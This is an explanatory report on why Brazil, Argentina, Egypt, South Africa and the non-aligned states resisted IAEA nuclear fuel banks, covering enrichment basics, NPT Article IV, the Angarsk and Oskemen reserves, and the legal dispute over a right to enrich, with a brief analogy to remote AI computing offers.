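# Why non-aligned states opposed nuclear fuel banks, and whether offers of remote AI computing would meet the same resistance

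## What is a nuclear fuel assurance, and why does enrichment divide states?

A nuclear fuel assurance is a promise to a state with nuclear reactors that it will get fuel from somewhere else if a supplier cuts off its fuel for political reasons. When a physical stock of uranium backs the promise, the arrangement is called a fuel bank.

From 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, and several governments proposed schemes of this kind. They hoped that states with a secure fuel supply would see less reason to build enrichment plants, which turn natural uranium into reactor fuel but can also make the explosive material for a bomb. Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and South Africa objected, as did two large groupings of developing states, the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) and the Group of 77 (G-77). They saw the schemes as a first step towards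 limiting a right that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. The IAEA's governing board still approved two fuel banks, in votes in 2009 and 2010.

States could propose a similar trade over artificial intelligence. Those with large stocks of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems could let other states use them over a network, on condition that the recipients build no large capacity of their own. Whether that offer would meet the same resistance depends on why states objected to the fuel banks, and understanding their objections requires some physics and treaty law.

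### What an enrichment plant does

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form whose atoms split and release energy in a reactor. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, an overview by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Some, such as Canada's Candu, run on natural uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium, or LEU.

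The two forms of uranium are chemically identical but differ in mass by a little over one percent, so plants separate them by weight. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, tall tubes in which a rotor spins at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions per minute. The heavier molecules collect towards the outer wall, leaving gas slightly richer in uranium-235 nearer the centre. A single pass enriches the gas very little, so the plant draws off the richer gas and sends it through more centrifuges.

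How much uranium and how much effort does this take? The standard formulas appear in MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics. One stream of uranium enters the plant, the feed. Two leave it: the enriched product and the depleted remainder, which engineers call tails. Write F, P and W for the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and w for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Neither uranium nor uranium-235 disappears along the way, so

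F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

and solving for the feed gives

F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

The effort has a measure of its own, the separative work unit (SWU). It carries the unit of kilograms, which is confusing, since it is not the mass of anything. It combines the quantity of uranium that passes through the plant with the degree of separation between the two outgoing streams:

S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

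For many enrichment technologies, the energy and capital a job requires both rise in proportion to S, so a buyer can treat enrichment as a service with a price per SWU.

Making one kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, in a plant that leaves 0.2 percent in its tails, takes (0.05 − 0.002) / (0.00711 − 0.002), or about 9.4 kilograms of natural uranium. About 8.4 kilograms of that end up as tails. The values of V for product, tails and feed are 2.65, 6.19 and 4.87. Multiplying each by its mass gives 2.65 + 51.94 − 45.73, or about 8.9 SWU. The World Nuclear Association gives the same figures for feed and SWU. If the operator leaves 0.25 percent in the tails instead, the work falls to 7.9 SWU, but the plant uses roughly one more kilogram of natural uranium. Operators therefore choose the tails level by comparing the price of uranium with the price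 of enrichment.

A typical large reactor, of 1,000 megawatts, needs about 140,000 SWU a year. European centrifuges each produce 40 to 100 SWU a year, so supplying one such reactor takes about 1,400 to 3,500 of them.

The same process that enriches uranium to 5 percent uranium-235 for reactors can enrich it to the 90 percent or more used in weapons. Most of the work comes early, when the plant still has to handle a large amount of unwanted uranium-238. By the time the material reaches reactor grade, most of the uranium-238 has gone into the tails, and further enrichment takes comparatively little extra effort. The trade body gives this as the reason governments treat enrichment plants as sensitive. A state with a plant large enough to fuel its reactors has done most of the industrial work towards a bomb, whether or not it intends to make one.

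Market concentration is a second reason why enrichment divides states. Of the 61.5 million SWU of commercial capacity that the World Nuclear Association counted for 2022, Russia's Rosatom had 27.1 million, the British-Dutch-German company Urenco 17.9 million, China's CNNC 8.9 million and France's Orano 7.5 million. Brazil and Japan together had 0.1 million, less than one large reactor uses in a year. Everyone else with a reactor that needs enriched fuel buys from very few suppliers, either directly or through a fuel maker.

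Importing states have much more to fear from a halt in deliveries than from high prices, because enrichment accounts for only about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Owning a share in a foreign plant does not remove the risk. Iran was one of five national owners of Eurodif, a French enrichment plant that ran from 1978. The partners had a claim on part of the output but no access to the technology, and Iran faced limits even on its claim to the output.

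### The bargain in the NPT

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, sorts its parties into two classes. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the full text on the website of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet that test, and every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

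Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), non-nuclear-weapon states may not make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities to verify that nobody diverts it to weapons. Article III puts no such duty on the five nuclear-weapon states. Their main undertakings are to refrain from passing weapons on or helping others to get them (Article I) and, with all other parties, to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament (Article VI).

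Article IV sets out what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return, apart from that promise on disarmament. Its first paragraph protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy ...". In the second, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Those able to do so must also help develop peaceful uses elsewhere, "with due consideration for the needs of the developing areas of the world". The article does not mention enrichment, and lawyers and diplomats have argued ever since about what that omission means.

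Safeguards do not remove the risk that a state will eventually use an enrichment plant to make weapons. Inspectors can establish whether a plant is making reactor fuel or something else, but Article X allows a party to leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger. A state could in principle build a plant under inspection, keep every rule, give notice and then reconfigure its centrifuges to enrich uranium for weapons. So the states that sell nuclear technology have wanted fewer enrichment plants as well as inspections.

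*The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman 2026) describes two methods that states have used to limit the spread of enrichment. One is export controls on the technology. The other is to make relying on the world market attractive, on the argument that a state with a reliable, formally guaranteed fuel supply can avoid the cost and trouble of building its own enrichment plant. Fuel assurances belong to the second method. In February 2004 US President George W. Bush proposed reliable access to reactor fuel for countries that would renounce enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel and is the other route to bomb material. According to Goodman, some governments suspected an attempt to take away their right to the technology. He spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department and regards voluntary fuel assurances as useful, so he has no motive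 to exaggerate the suspicion.

Bush proposed what this report calls a renunciation condition, under which a state gets access to a shared supply only if it gives up national capacity. Some later schemes included such a condition and others did not. To a government that had already agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and had opened its facilities to inspectors, the condition seemed to demand a further concession for something the treaty had already promised it.

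### The IAEA and its Board of Governors

The proposals went to the IAEA, which has two jobs that are in tension. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the agency's founding Statute, in force since 1957, which directs it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes.

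The Statute also shows that the idea of a fuel bank was not new in 2004. Article IX allows members to give nuclear material to the agency, which may store it in its own depots and direct its delivery to other members. Article III forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its assistance if they are incompatible with the Statute, and it requires respect for "the sovereign rights of States". Supporters of fuel banks could cite Article IX, while opponents of requiring states to renounce enrichment in exchange for fuel could cite Article III.

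All member states meet once a year in the General Conference. There were 182 by September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026). The 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the decisions. It approves safeguards agreements, makes recommendations on the budget and appoints the director general, subject to the Conference's approval. It also had to vote on the fuel banks.

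States join the Board by designation or election. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, this fills 13 seats in practice. The General Conference elects the other 22 members, who serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately to the same kind of seat. Eleven of the elected seats go to Latin America, Africa, and the Middle East and South Asia. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. Except on budget matters, decisions normally require a simple majority of those present and voting. Whether a proposal passes can therefore depend on which countries hold seats that year.

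Some states distrusted this arrangement before the agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the negotiations over the Board from archival records. The draft Statute that governments discussed in 1955 and 1956 reserved some seats for the leading suppliers of technology and others for the main producers of nuclear material. Burma feared a "monopoly". Egypt thought that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. India's delegate went furthest, warning that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, the atomic age would bring "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any that has been experienced hitherto". Half a century later, developing states again suspected that a technically advanced minority was writing rules for everyone else.

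### Who "the non-aligned" were

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) is a loose group of states. It dates from 1961, when states that wanted to stay out of both Cold War camps held their first summit in Belgrade. *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US foundation, lists 121 members, including Egypt and South Africa. The movement has no constitution or permanent secretariat, though its members coordinate through a Vienna chapter. It decides by consensus, which in its practice requires substantial agreement but not unanimity. Its members include Iran, India, Pakistan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, whose nuclear interests have little in common. A NAM statement is therefore good evidence of the shared diplomatic position but weaker evidence of how any one member will act when the Board votes.

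Two of the most important objectors, Brazil and Argentina, were not members of the Non-Aligned Movement. Brazil has never joined, though it often sends observers to the movement's meetings. Argentina became an observer in 1964 and a full member in 1973, according to IPS News, but President Carlos Menem withdrew it in 1991. The German monthly Blätter dates his announcement to 19 September of that year. His foreign minister said the movement had lost its purpose with the end of the Cold War. MercoPress' *Argentina obtains Non-Aligned Movement observer status* (2009) reported that the summit at Sharm el-Sheikh admitted Argentina as an observer in July 2009, a few months before the first Board vote on a fuel bank.

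Both countries therefore acted mainly through the G-77, the developing countries' negotiating group in the UN system. Its membership overlaps heavily with the NAM's, and the two groups have run a joint coordinating committee in New York since 1994.

Brazil and Argentina also had enrichment programmes to protect. Brazil has produced small quantities of enriched uranium since 2009, with centrifuges of its own design. Argentina restarted its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 2010, after more than two decades without production, and stopped again in 2018. The Board voted in the same years that Brazil began production and Argentina restarted its plant, so besides the principle at stake, a limit on enrichment would have affected a working programme in each country.

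The G-77 usually issues its statements in the name of "the Group of 77 and China", a label that can be misleading here. China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Its national company had about a seventh of the world's commercial enrichment capacity in 2022 and is seeking export customers, so China is a likely seller of fuel. China also has its own vote on the Board, as Brazil and Argentina do when they hold seats, and the group's statements do not commit it to vote a particular way.

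## How would the proposed fuel banks have worked?

Governments had tried to agree on fuel guarantees before, in the IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply, which worked from 1980 to 1987 without reaching agreement. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by outside experts, gave several reasons why initiatives of that period failed: governments did not worry enough about the spread of nuclear weapons, the economic incentives were seldom strong enough, and many states took pride in their own nuclear programmes and expected technological spin-offs from them.

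### Fuel in exchange for renunciation

Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA, revived the idea in October 2003. According to the International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament*, he wanted states to confine enrichment and reprocessing to plants under multinational control, with an assurance that legitimate customers would get their fuel. In the long term, he wanted this to apply to every state, including those that already had plants.

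The renunciation condition in President Bush's February 2004 proposal required sacrifices only from states without plants. Horner and Meier point out in *Talks on Fuel Bank Stalled at IAEA* that Bush also called for a ban on exporting the relevant technology to states that did not already operate such facilities. A government that turned down the fuel would therefore still have had trouble buying the equipment, which made the offer look much less voluntary.

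ElBaradei appointed his expert group in June 2004. Its members came from 26 countries, by the IAEA's count, and served in a personal capacity. *Nuclear Fuel Banks* (2009), a US State Department cable to American embassies, mentions participants from Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, so nationals of all four main objecting states contributed to the report.

The experts found that the market already met most needs. One Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries within two years, and enrichment from three companies. For states that still worried about supply, the report described three levels of guarantee. Enrichment companies could promise to stand in for one another, governments could back that promise, or the IAEA could act as guarantor, either by owning uranium or by relying on supplier states to honour its commitments. States could also go further by turning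 national plants into multinational ones or building new plants together.

The IAEA report took a middle position on renunciation. Its experts expected that a state with an IAEA guarantee would probably have to give up its own path to enrichment and reprocessing, and accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared activities. But participation would be voluntary, and the renunciation would last at least as long as the supply contract but need not be permanent. The experts did not specify where permitted research would end and forbidden construction would begin. They also said that a binding rule against national enrichment plants would change the scope of Article IV. Non-nuclear-weapon states would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to everyone and the nuclear-weapon states took further steps to disarm.

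In their own offers, suppliers kept the condition that customers give up enrichment and reprocessing. In September 2005 the United States announced that it would dilute up to 17.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor-grade material, as a reserve for states that met this condition. In June 2006 six states with commercial enrichment plants (France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) proposed that their companies cover for each other if a customer lost its supply. The customers had to be states that had chosen "not to pursue sensitive fuel cycle activities".

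Twelve more proposals followed between May 2006 and October 2007, according to *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011), a volume of studies Yudin edited for the UN's disarmament research institute. Most came from governments or companies that sold fuel.

Some of the proposed fuel banks were only written guarantees of supply, with no stock of uranium. Britain led one of these, first called an enrichment bond and later a Nuclear Fuel Assurance. Under a draft model agreement that the IAEA circulated, the supplier's government would promise not to interrupt deliveries so long as the customer met the supplier's international obligations and its published export licensing standards. A government gives up very little by making such a promise until it has to keep it. A state that fears a broken contract may also see limited value in a second promise from the same government.

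### Russia's reserve and Germany's plant

In January 2006 President Vladimir Putin called for a network of international fuel cycle centres, and in May 2007 Russia and Kazakhstan agreed to found the first of them, the International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk in Siberia. The centre is a company in which states buy shares. It had no centrifuges of its own and reserved 600,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year at the existing Russian plant next door. A 10 percent shareholder had a claim to 60,000 SWU a year, roughly half of what a large reactor needs, but the shareholder's staff would not see the enrichment technology.

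In June 2007 Russia added a fuel bank at the same site. Russia would set aside 120 tonnes of LEU as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that goes through centrifuges, for IAEA members that had lost their supply. It would own the material until delivery and pay for storage, security and inspection. The IAEA valued the stock at about 250 million dollars when it signed the agreement with Russia in March 2010.

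The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the rules and a model contract for the Russian fuel bank in November 2009, and from then on the director general could release fuel without asking the Board again. Anton Khlopkov, who wrote the Russian study in Yudin's volume, explains that the Board might include the states that had cut off the customer, and they could try to block the release. Russia would have no say over individual customers either. On notice from the director general, it would have to arrange the export licences and deliver the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. Horner explains in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that ownership would pass there to the IAEA and immediately afterwards to the customer, which would have paid in advance.

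A state in a dispute with Russia would still depend on Russia to honor the agreement. The uranium stays on Russian soil until it is shipped, and either party can end the agreement with a year's notice.

Germany's plan, the Multilateral Enrichment Sanctuary Project, addressed that weakness by proposing a new multinational enrichment plant in an area that the IAEA would administer, so no single supplier's government would control the site. The plant could also keep producing after a stockpile would have run out. But the plan needed a host willing to hand over the territory and investors willing to pay for the plant, and it remained a proposal. Russia's two schemes needed no new centrifuges, and by the end of 2010 their construction costs had come to about a million dollars, for a storage building.

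### A bank owned by the IAEA

The other scheme to reach a vote began in September 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American foundation, pledged 50 million dollars towards a stock of LEU that the IAEA would own and control. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, an adviser to the foundation, according to Arms Control Today (2015). NTI would provide it only if, within two years, states contributed another 100 million dollars in cash or uranium and the IAEA approved the bank. NTI left the agency and its members to decide the bank's location, structure and terms of access.

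The United States pledged 49.5 million dollars, the European Union up to 25 million euros, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait 10 million dollars each, and Norway 5 million. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* puts the European share at 32 million dollars, which brings the total from governments to about 106 million. Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 took the sum past the target, but the Board did not approve the bank until December 2010, after NTI had extended its deadline three times. None of the money came from the agency's regular budget, so poorer members did not have to pay for a service they might never use.

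Kazakhstan offered to host the IAEA bank, which is now at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. The table compares the terms of the Angarsk reserve with the conditions of access that the IAEA now publishes for its bank.

| | Angarsk reserve | IAEA LEU bank |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Russia, until delivery | IAEA |
| Location | Angarsk, Russia | Oskemen, Kazakhstan |
| Size | 120 tonnes | 60 to 80 tonnes in the 2010 plan, later up to 90 |
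| Funding | Russia | NTI and voluntary pledges by governments |
| Price to the customer | Average of recent spot prices | Full cost of restocking the bank |
| Trigger | Supply disrupted for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial | Supply disrupted by exceptional circumstances, with no LEU available from the market, another state or any other source |
| Safeguards agreement | Must cover all peaceful nuclear activities of a non-nuclear-weapon state | Comprehensive agreement, covering the LEU supplied |
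| Safeguards record | No diversion found, no open issue before the Board | The same |
| Who decides | IAEA director general | IAEA director general |

Neither bank requires states to have an Additional Protocol, although the 2005 experts had expected an IAEA guarantee to require it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative confirms that states without the protocol are eligible.

The conditions for releasing fuel from the IAEA and Angarsk banks differ more than they seem to. The 2009 draft for the IAEA bank used the same test as Angarsk. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), a research institute, doubted that the director general could apply it, because the agency does not know what fuel contracts say and has no competence to judge which side broke one. Under the present wording, the director general has to establish that circumstances are exceptional and that the state cannot find fuel elsewhere, and has less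 need to rule on a supplier's motives.

According to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, the 150 million dollars would buy 60 to 80 tonnes of LEU, roughly one full core of a typical power reactor. Operators replace only part of the core at a time. Khlopkov estimates that 600,000 SWU will produce the first cores of two 1,000-megawatt reactors or refuel five or six such reactors for a year, so a full core takes about as much enrichment as two and a half to three annual reloads. If the same ratio holds for tonnage, a reload takes roughly 20 to 32 tonnes, and the bank could keep one reactor running for about three years.

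That would be a substantial reserve for a country with a single reactor, but it would not help much if a supplier cut off several customers at once or if the customer had a large programme. There were 439 power reactors in the world at the time.

### How the renunciation condition disappeared

The first draft of the agreement on the Angarsk enrichment centre admitted only participants from states that "do not have uranium enrichment facilities on their territory". In discussions at the IAEA, a number of governments said they were not prepared to give up the right to enrich. They included not only Argentina and South Africa but also Australia, Canada, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which was Russia's partner in the centre. Shortly before the signing in May 2007, the negotiators replaced the requirement with a preference. The final text says that the centre serves "primarily" participants from states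 that do not develop enrichment at home.

At an IAEA conference in 2006, the agency's legal adviser, Johan Rautenbach, also made a legal argument against such conditions, pointing to the Statute's limits on political conditions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that by 2009 Russia was promising that its reserve would involve no "explicit or implicit" waiver of rights. In *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei (2009) also wanted a bank that required no state to give up rights under the NPT. It would be open to every state in compliance with its safeguards obligations and would release material by non-political criteria fixed in advance.

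In the next sentence, however, ElBaradei said that states should go on to place all new enrichment and reprocessing exclusively under multilateral control, and then bring existing plants under it as well. He had told the UN the same thing four months earlier, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *31st plenary meeting* (2008), where he also warned that any mechanism that "smacks of inequality or dependency" would never get started. His plan was more even-handed than Bush's, because it would eventually have covered the nuclear-weapon states' plants too. But a government could find nothing to object to in the bank's terms and still suspect that limits on its own enrichment would come next, because ElBaradei, the official in charge of the project, had said they should.

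The November 2010 proposal for the IAEA bank stated that members' rights, including the right to establish or expand their own fuel production, "shall remain intact" and that the guaranteed supply mechanisms would not diminish them in any way. It added that a country need not give up a national fuel cycle to receive LEU, and that the new options were in addition to existing rights. An American official told Horner that the document's tone reflected discussions with other governments. By then, only the United States' own uranium reserve still carried the renunciation condition.

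The remaining restrictions apply only to the uranium the banks supply. A customer of either bank may not enrich the supplied LEU further or reprocess the resulting spent fuel unless the IAEA agrees. The banks' rules do not stop it from doing either with other uranium in its own safeguarded plants.

### From a cut-off to loaded fuel

A state with one 1,000-megawatt reactor and a clean safeguards record might buy all its fuel from one foreign company. If that company's government stopped issuing export licences after a diplomatic quarrel, the reactor would keep running on the fuel already inside it. The state would have until the next planned refuelling, perhaps a year away, to find another source of fuel.

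Under the published criteria, a country that has lost a supplier can use the bank only if it cannot obtain low-enriched uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means. It therefore has to ask the remaining suppliers first. Each of them can refuse, and so can the government that licenses its exports. If one of them supplies the fuel, the country does not need the bank. John Ritch, who then headed the World Nuclear Association, found it hard to see how the scheme would work. World Nuclear News quoted him as saying that nobody had explained why governments that had refused fuel to a law-abiding country would then supply it through the IAEA. His members sell fuel and had an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The best reply is that the IAEA already owns the bank's uranium, so nobody has to ask those governments again.

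The state now applies to the director general, who checks whether it meets the criteria and can turn it down. He may decide that the circumstances are not exceptional or that the state has not exhausted its alternatives. He keeps the Board informed, but it does not vote on the request. The Board can still affect the outcome, because a state is ineligible while the Board is considering any issue about that state's safeguards, even one that has been on the agenda for a year without a finding of a violation.

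If the director general approves, the state signs a supply agreement and pays, and it could balk at either step. The agreement restricts how the uranium can be used and brings it under the IAEA's rules on safeguards, safety and physical protection. The price is the cost of refilling the bank, and uranium may well have become expensive in a crisis serious enough to open it. At the prices behind the 2010 plan (150 million dollars for 60 to 80 tonnes), a 25-tonne reload would have cost 47 to 63 million dollars. The IAEA gives no credit, and the plant at Oskemen starts preparing the shipment only after the money arrives.

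The cylinders then leave by train. Kazakhstan operates the storage site and could in principle obstruct the shipment, so the 2010 plan called for a host agreement giving the IAEA the right to move LEU in and out. Kazakhstan also has no ocean port, so most deliveries have to cross a neighbouring country. In September 2018 the IAEA signed a transit contract with Tenex, a Russian state-owned uranium exporter, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. If the train takes that route, the customer needs Russia's cooperation even though the uranium belongs to the IAEA. This would be a serious problem if Russia was the supplier that had cut the customer off.

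The uranium hexafluoride that a buyer receives still has to be made into reactor fuel. A fabrication plant converts it into uranium dioxide, forms that into fuel, loads the fuel into metal rods and bundles the rods into assemblies, whose design varies by reactor. More than a dozen countries have fabrication plants, according to the International Peace Institute, but far fewer companies are likely to make the design that a given reactor takes, and the one that knows it best may well be the supplier that has just stopped delivering. The fabricator can refuse the job, or its government can block the export of the finished assemblies. Neither bank promises anything about fabrication, and the US State Department cable records that non-aligned states had raised this stage as a problem at the Board meeting of June 2009.

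If a fabricator agrees and its government issues the licence, the assemblies go to the power station. The buying state's nuclear regulator has to accept them, which can take time if the manufacturer has not supplied that reactor before. The operator then shuts the reactor down, replaces part of the core and starts it again. Meanwhile, the IAEA uses the state's payment to buy new LEU. If the dispute lasts, the state will need another reload in a year or so, and it will have to show again that nobody else will sell to it.

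## Does Article IV give states a right to enrich?

Neither fuel bank, in the form that reached the Board of Governors, required a customer to give up enrichment. The objecting states still invoked Article IV of the NPT, so their legal case depends on what that article protects. The text and negotiating record make it fairly clear that a non-nuclear-weapon state may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under safeguards, and that no other state has to sell it the technology. It is much less clear whether other states may discourage it from enriching, and most of the dispute over fuel banks falls under that question.

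### What the text permits

Article IV opens with the words "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right" of the parties to peaceful nuclear energy. Lawyers call this a savings clause because it preserves a right that states already had. Goodman reads it the same way and traces the right to each state's sovereignty over its own resources. A government may therefore enrich uranium unless another provision forbids it, even if the treaty does not mention enrichment.

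Producing reactor fuel in an inspected plant does not breach Article II's ban on nuclear weapons. Article IV lists only Articles I and II as limits on the right, but this does not exempt states from safeguards, which Article III requires separately.

Article III makes it hard to argue that the right in Article IV covers running reactors but not making their fuel. The argument for that narrow reading is that Article IV mentions the "production and use of nuclear energy", and producing energy is different from producing fuel, which most states with reactors import. But Article III allows parties to export equipment for the "processing, use or production of special fissionable material", a category that includes enriched uranium, to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes if safeguards apply. The drafters would have had little reason to regulate such exports if the buyers were forbidden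 to use the equipment.

### What the negotiators rejected

According to Goodman, several countries proposed amendments in the 1960s that would have named a right to fuel cycle technology and required suppliers to provide reactor fuel. The negotiators did not adopt them. Goodman, relying on a 1980 history of the treaty by the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker, concludes that the negotiators deliberately left Article IV unspecific. If they had adopted the supply requirement, importers would have had a right to roughly what the fuel banks later offered them with conditions.

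The United States also told other governments that, in its view, the promise of the "fullest possible exchange" did not compel anyone to hand over material or technology, or override existing laws and policies, including export controls and intellectual property rights.

The United States was more accommodating on enrichment itself. It told the other negotiators that the treaty did not prohibit enriching uranium or stockpiling the product, so long as both the process and the product were under IAEA safeguards. The Johnson administration repeated this to the Senate in the 1968 ratification hearings.

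Goodman considers the American statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the talks, drafted the text and decided how to answer other countries' amendments. That slightly overstates their authority, since parties agree to a text, and one drafter's understanding of it does not bind the rest. The assurance about enrichment carries weight because it conflicts with what the United States later wanted. Having told other countries in the 1960s that they could enrich, the United States is badly placed to argue that they signed the option away.

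The rejected amendments are good evidence that no state has a duty to supply enrichment technology, but weak evidence against the freedom to enrich, because the United States confirmed that freedom during the same negotiations. Under the customary rules set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a negotiating record is only a supplementary aid for confirming a reading or resolving an ambiguity.

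### How governments read the article now

The NAM members that have joined the treaty give Article IV its broadest reading. In *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2013), a working paper for a review meeting, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT claimed that every party has the right to develop "a full national nuclear fuel cycle". The group argued that the treaty does not restrict technology according to its "sensitivity" and requires only that the technology be under safeguards. It called on suppliers to remove their export restrictions immediately.

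Iran holds the same view and states it more bluntly. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026) quotes an Iranian working paper of March 2026 that extends the right to all peaceful nuclear activities, "including enrichment and reprocessing". Egypt is more guarded. At a UN conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, its delegation argued that suppliers breach the treaty when they demand more than a comprehensive safeguards agreement (Delegation of Egypt, 2023). It accepted inspection of all nuclear facilities and did not mention enrichment by name.

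Several Western governments and scholars read Article IV as allowing states to enrich without obliging others to help them. Goodman takes this position and cites an article by Henry Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni with a more strongly worded title, "Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel". Britain told the 2026 review conference that the treaty confers no "standalone right" to enrichment and no "automatic entitlement" to sensitive technologies, according to the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026), a transcript made by speech recognition. Britain's statement could mean that states have no freedom to enrich, or only that nobody has to give them the means. The treaty text supports only the second reading.

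Others stress that the right depends on good conduct. According to Pandey, the United States told the 2005 review conference that the right was not "unconditional". Goodman explains that governments presume activities under safeguards are peaceful, but a state that diverts material or hides facilities loses that presumption. His example is Iran, which the Board found in non-compliance in 2005.

Article IV contains no procedure for deciding when a state has forfeited the right or how the state can regain it. In practice, the Board makes a finding of non-compliance, and the UN Security Council may impose sanctions under the UN Charter rather than the NPT. This mattered greatly for Iran but has little bearing on the fuel bank dispute, because the Board had made no such finding against Brazil, Argentina, Egypt or South Africa. Even on this reading, those states kept whatever rights Article IV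 recognises.

### A liberty, a claim and a protection

These positions are closer than they sound, because people use "a right to enrich" to mean three different things. A liberty to enrich means that a state breaks no rule by enriching. A claim to the technology means that someone else has a duty to supply it. A protection means that other states have a duty not to apply certain kinds of pressure. Similarly, a person may be free to open a bakery on their own land even though the local mill has no duty to sell them flour and the supermarket has no duty to keep its bread prices high. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld drew distinctions of this sort in the 1910s.

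Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that states are free to enrich uranium, at least if they comply with their safeguards obligations. The IAEA's experts assumed this in 2005 when they wrote that a binding rule against national enrichment plants would change the scope of Article IV.

The claim to technology is much weaker. Parties have a duty to facilitate exchange, and a supplier that refused all nuclear cooperation with a law-abiding party would have trouble reconciling its refusal with the treaty. But "fullest possible" does not identify any particular item, and the negotiators rejected wording that would have. A supplier that sells reactors and trains physicists but withholds its centrifuges can plausibly say that it has met its duty.

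The non-aligned states also accept that suppliers should sometimes withhold technology to prevent proliferation. In the 2013 paper, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT demanded a complete ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty. Egypt complained in 2023 that the suppliers restricting treaty members were cooperating with non-members. The non-aligned states think a buyer should qualify if it has joined the treaty and accepted full safeguards, while the suppliers also consider what it wants to buy.

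The claim that Article IV protects states from pressure has the least support in the text. The words "nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" govern how the treaty is read and do not forbid governments to argue, bargain or offer inducements. The phrase "without discrimination" provides a stronger argument, because a rule that let Germany, the Netherlands and Japan enrich but stopped other non-nuclear-weapon states from starting would be hard to reconcile with it. Pandey quotes a legal scholar, X. Zhang, who observed in 2024 that advanced industrial countries may in effect enjoy "a broader 'inalienable right'".

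The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT claims much more than equal treatment. It rejects "any attempt aimed at discouraging certain peaceful nuclear activities" on the grounds of their supposed sensitivity. If Article IV protected states that broadly, most fuel assurances would violate it, because their sponsors hoped to make national enrichment less attractive.

### Can an optional offer infringe a right?

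If a state may buy from a fuel bank when its supplier fails, and may go on enriching whether or not it uses the bank, the offer leaves it as free to enrich as before. The offer also does not deny it any technology that it could otherwise have obtained. A supplier might later refuse to sell it centrifuges on the ground that guaranteed fuel makes them unnecessary, but the state should then object to that refusal, not to the fuel bank.

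The remaining protection is the one against discouragement, and the non-aligned version of it is too broad. Cheap enrichment services on the world market also discourage states from building their own plants, probably more effectively than an emergency stockpile does, yet no government argues that a Russian or European enrichment company violates Article IV by lowering its prices. An objection to the bank but not the price cut must therefore rest on something other than the effect. One possible difference is intention, since a company cuts prices to win customers and governments set up the banks to limit the spread of a technology, but the treaty does not forbid governments to pursue that aim by persuasion.

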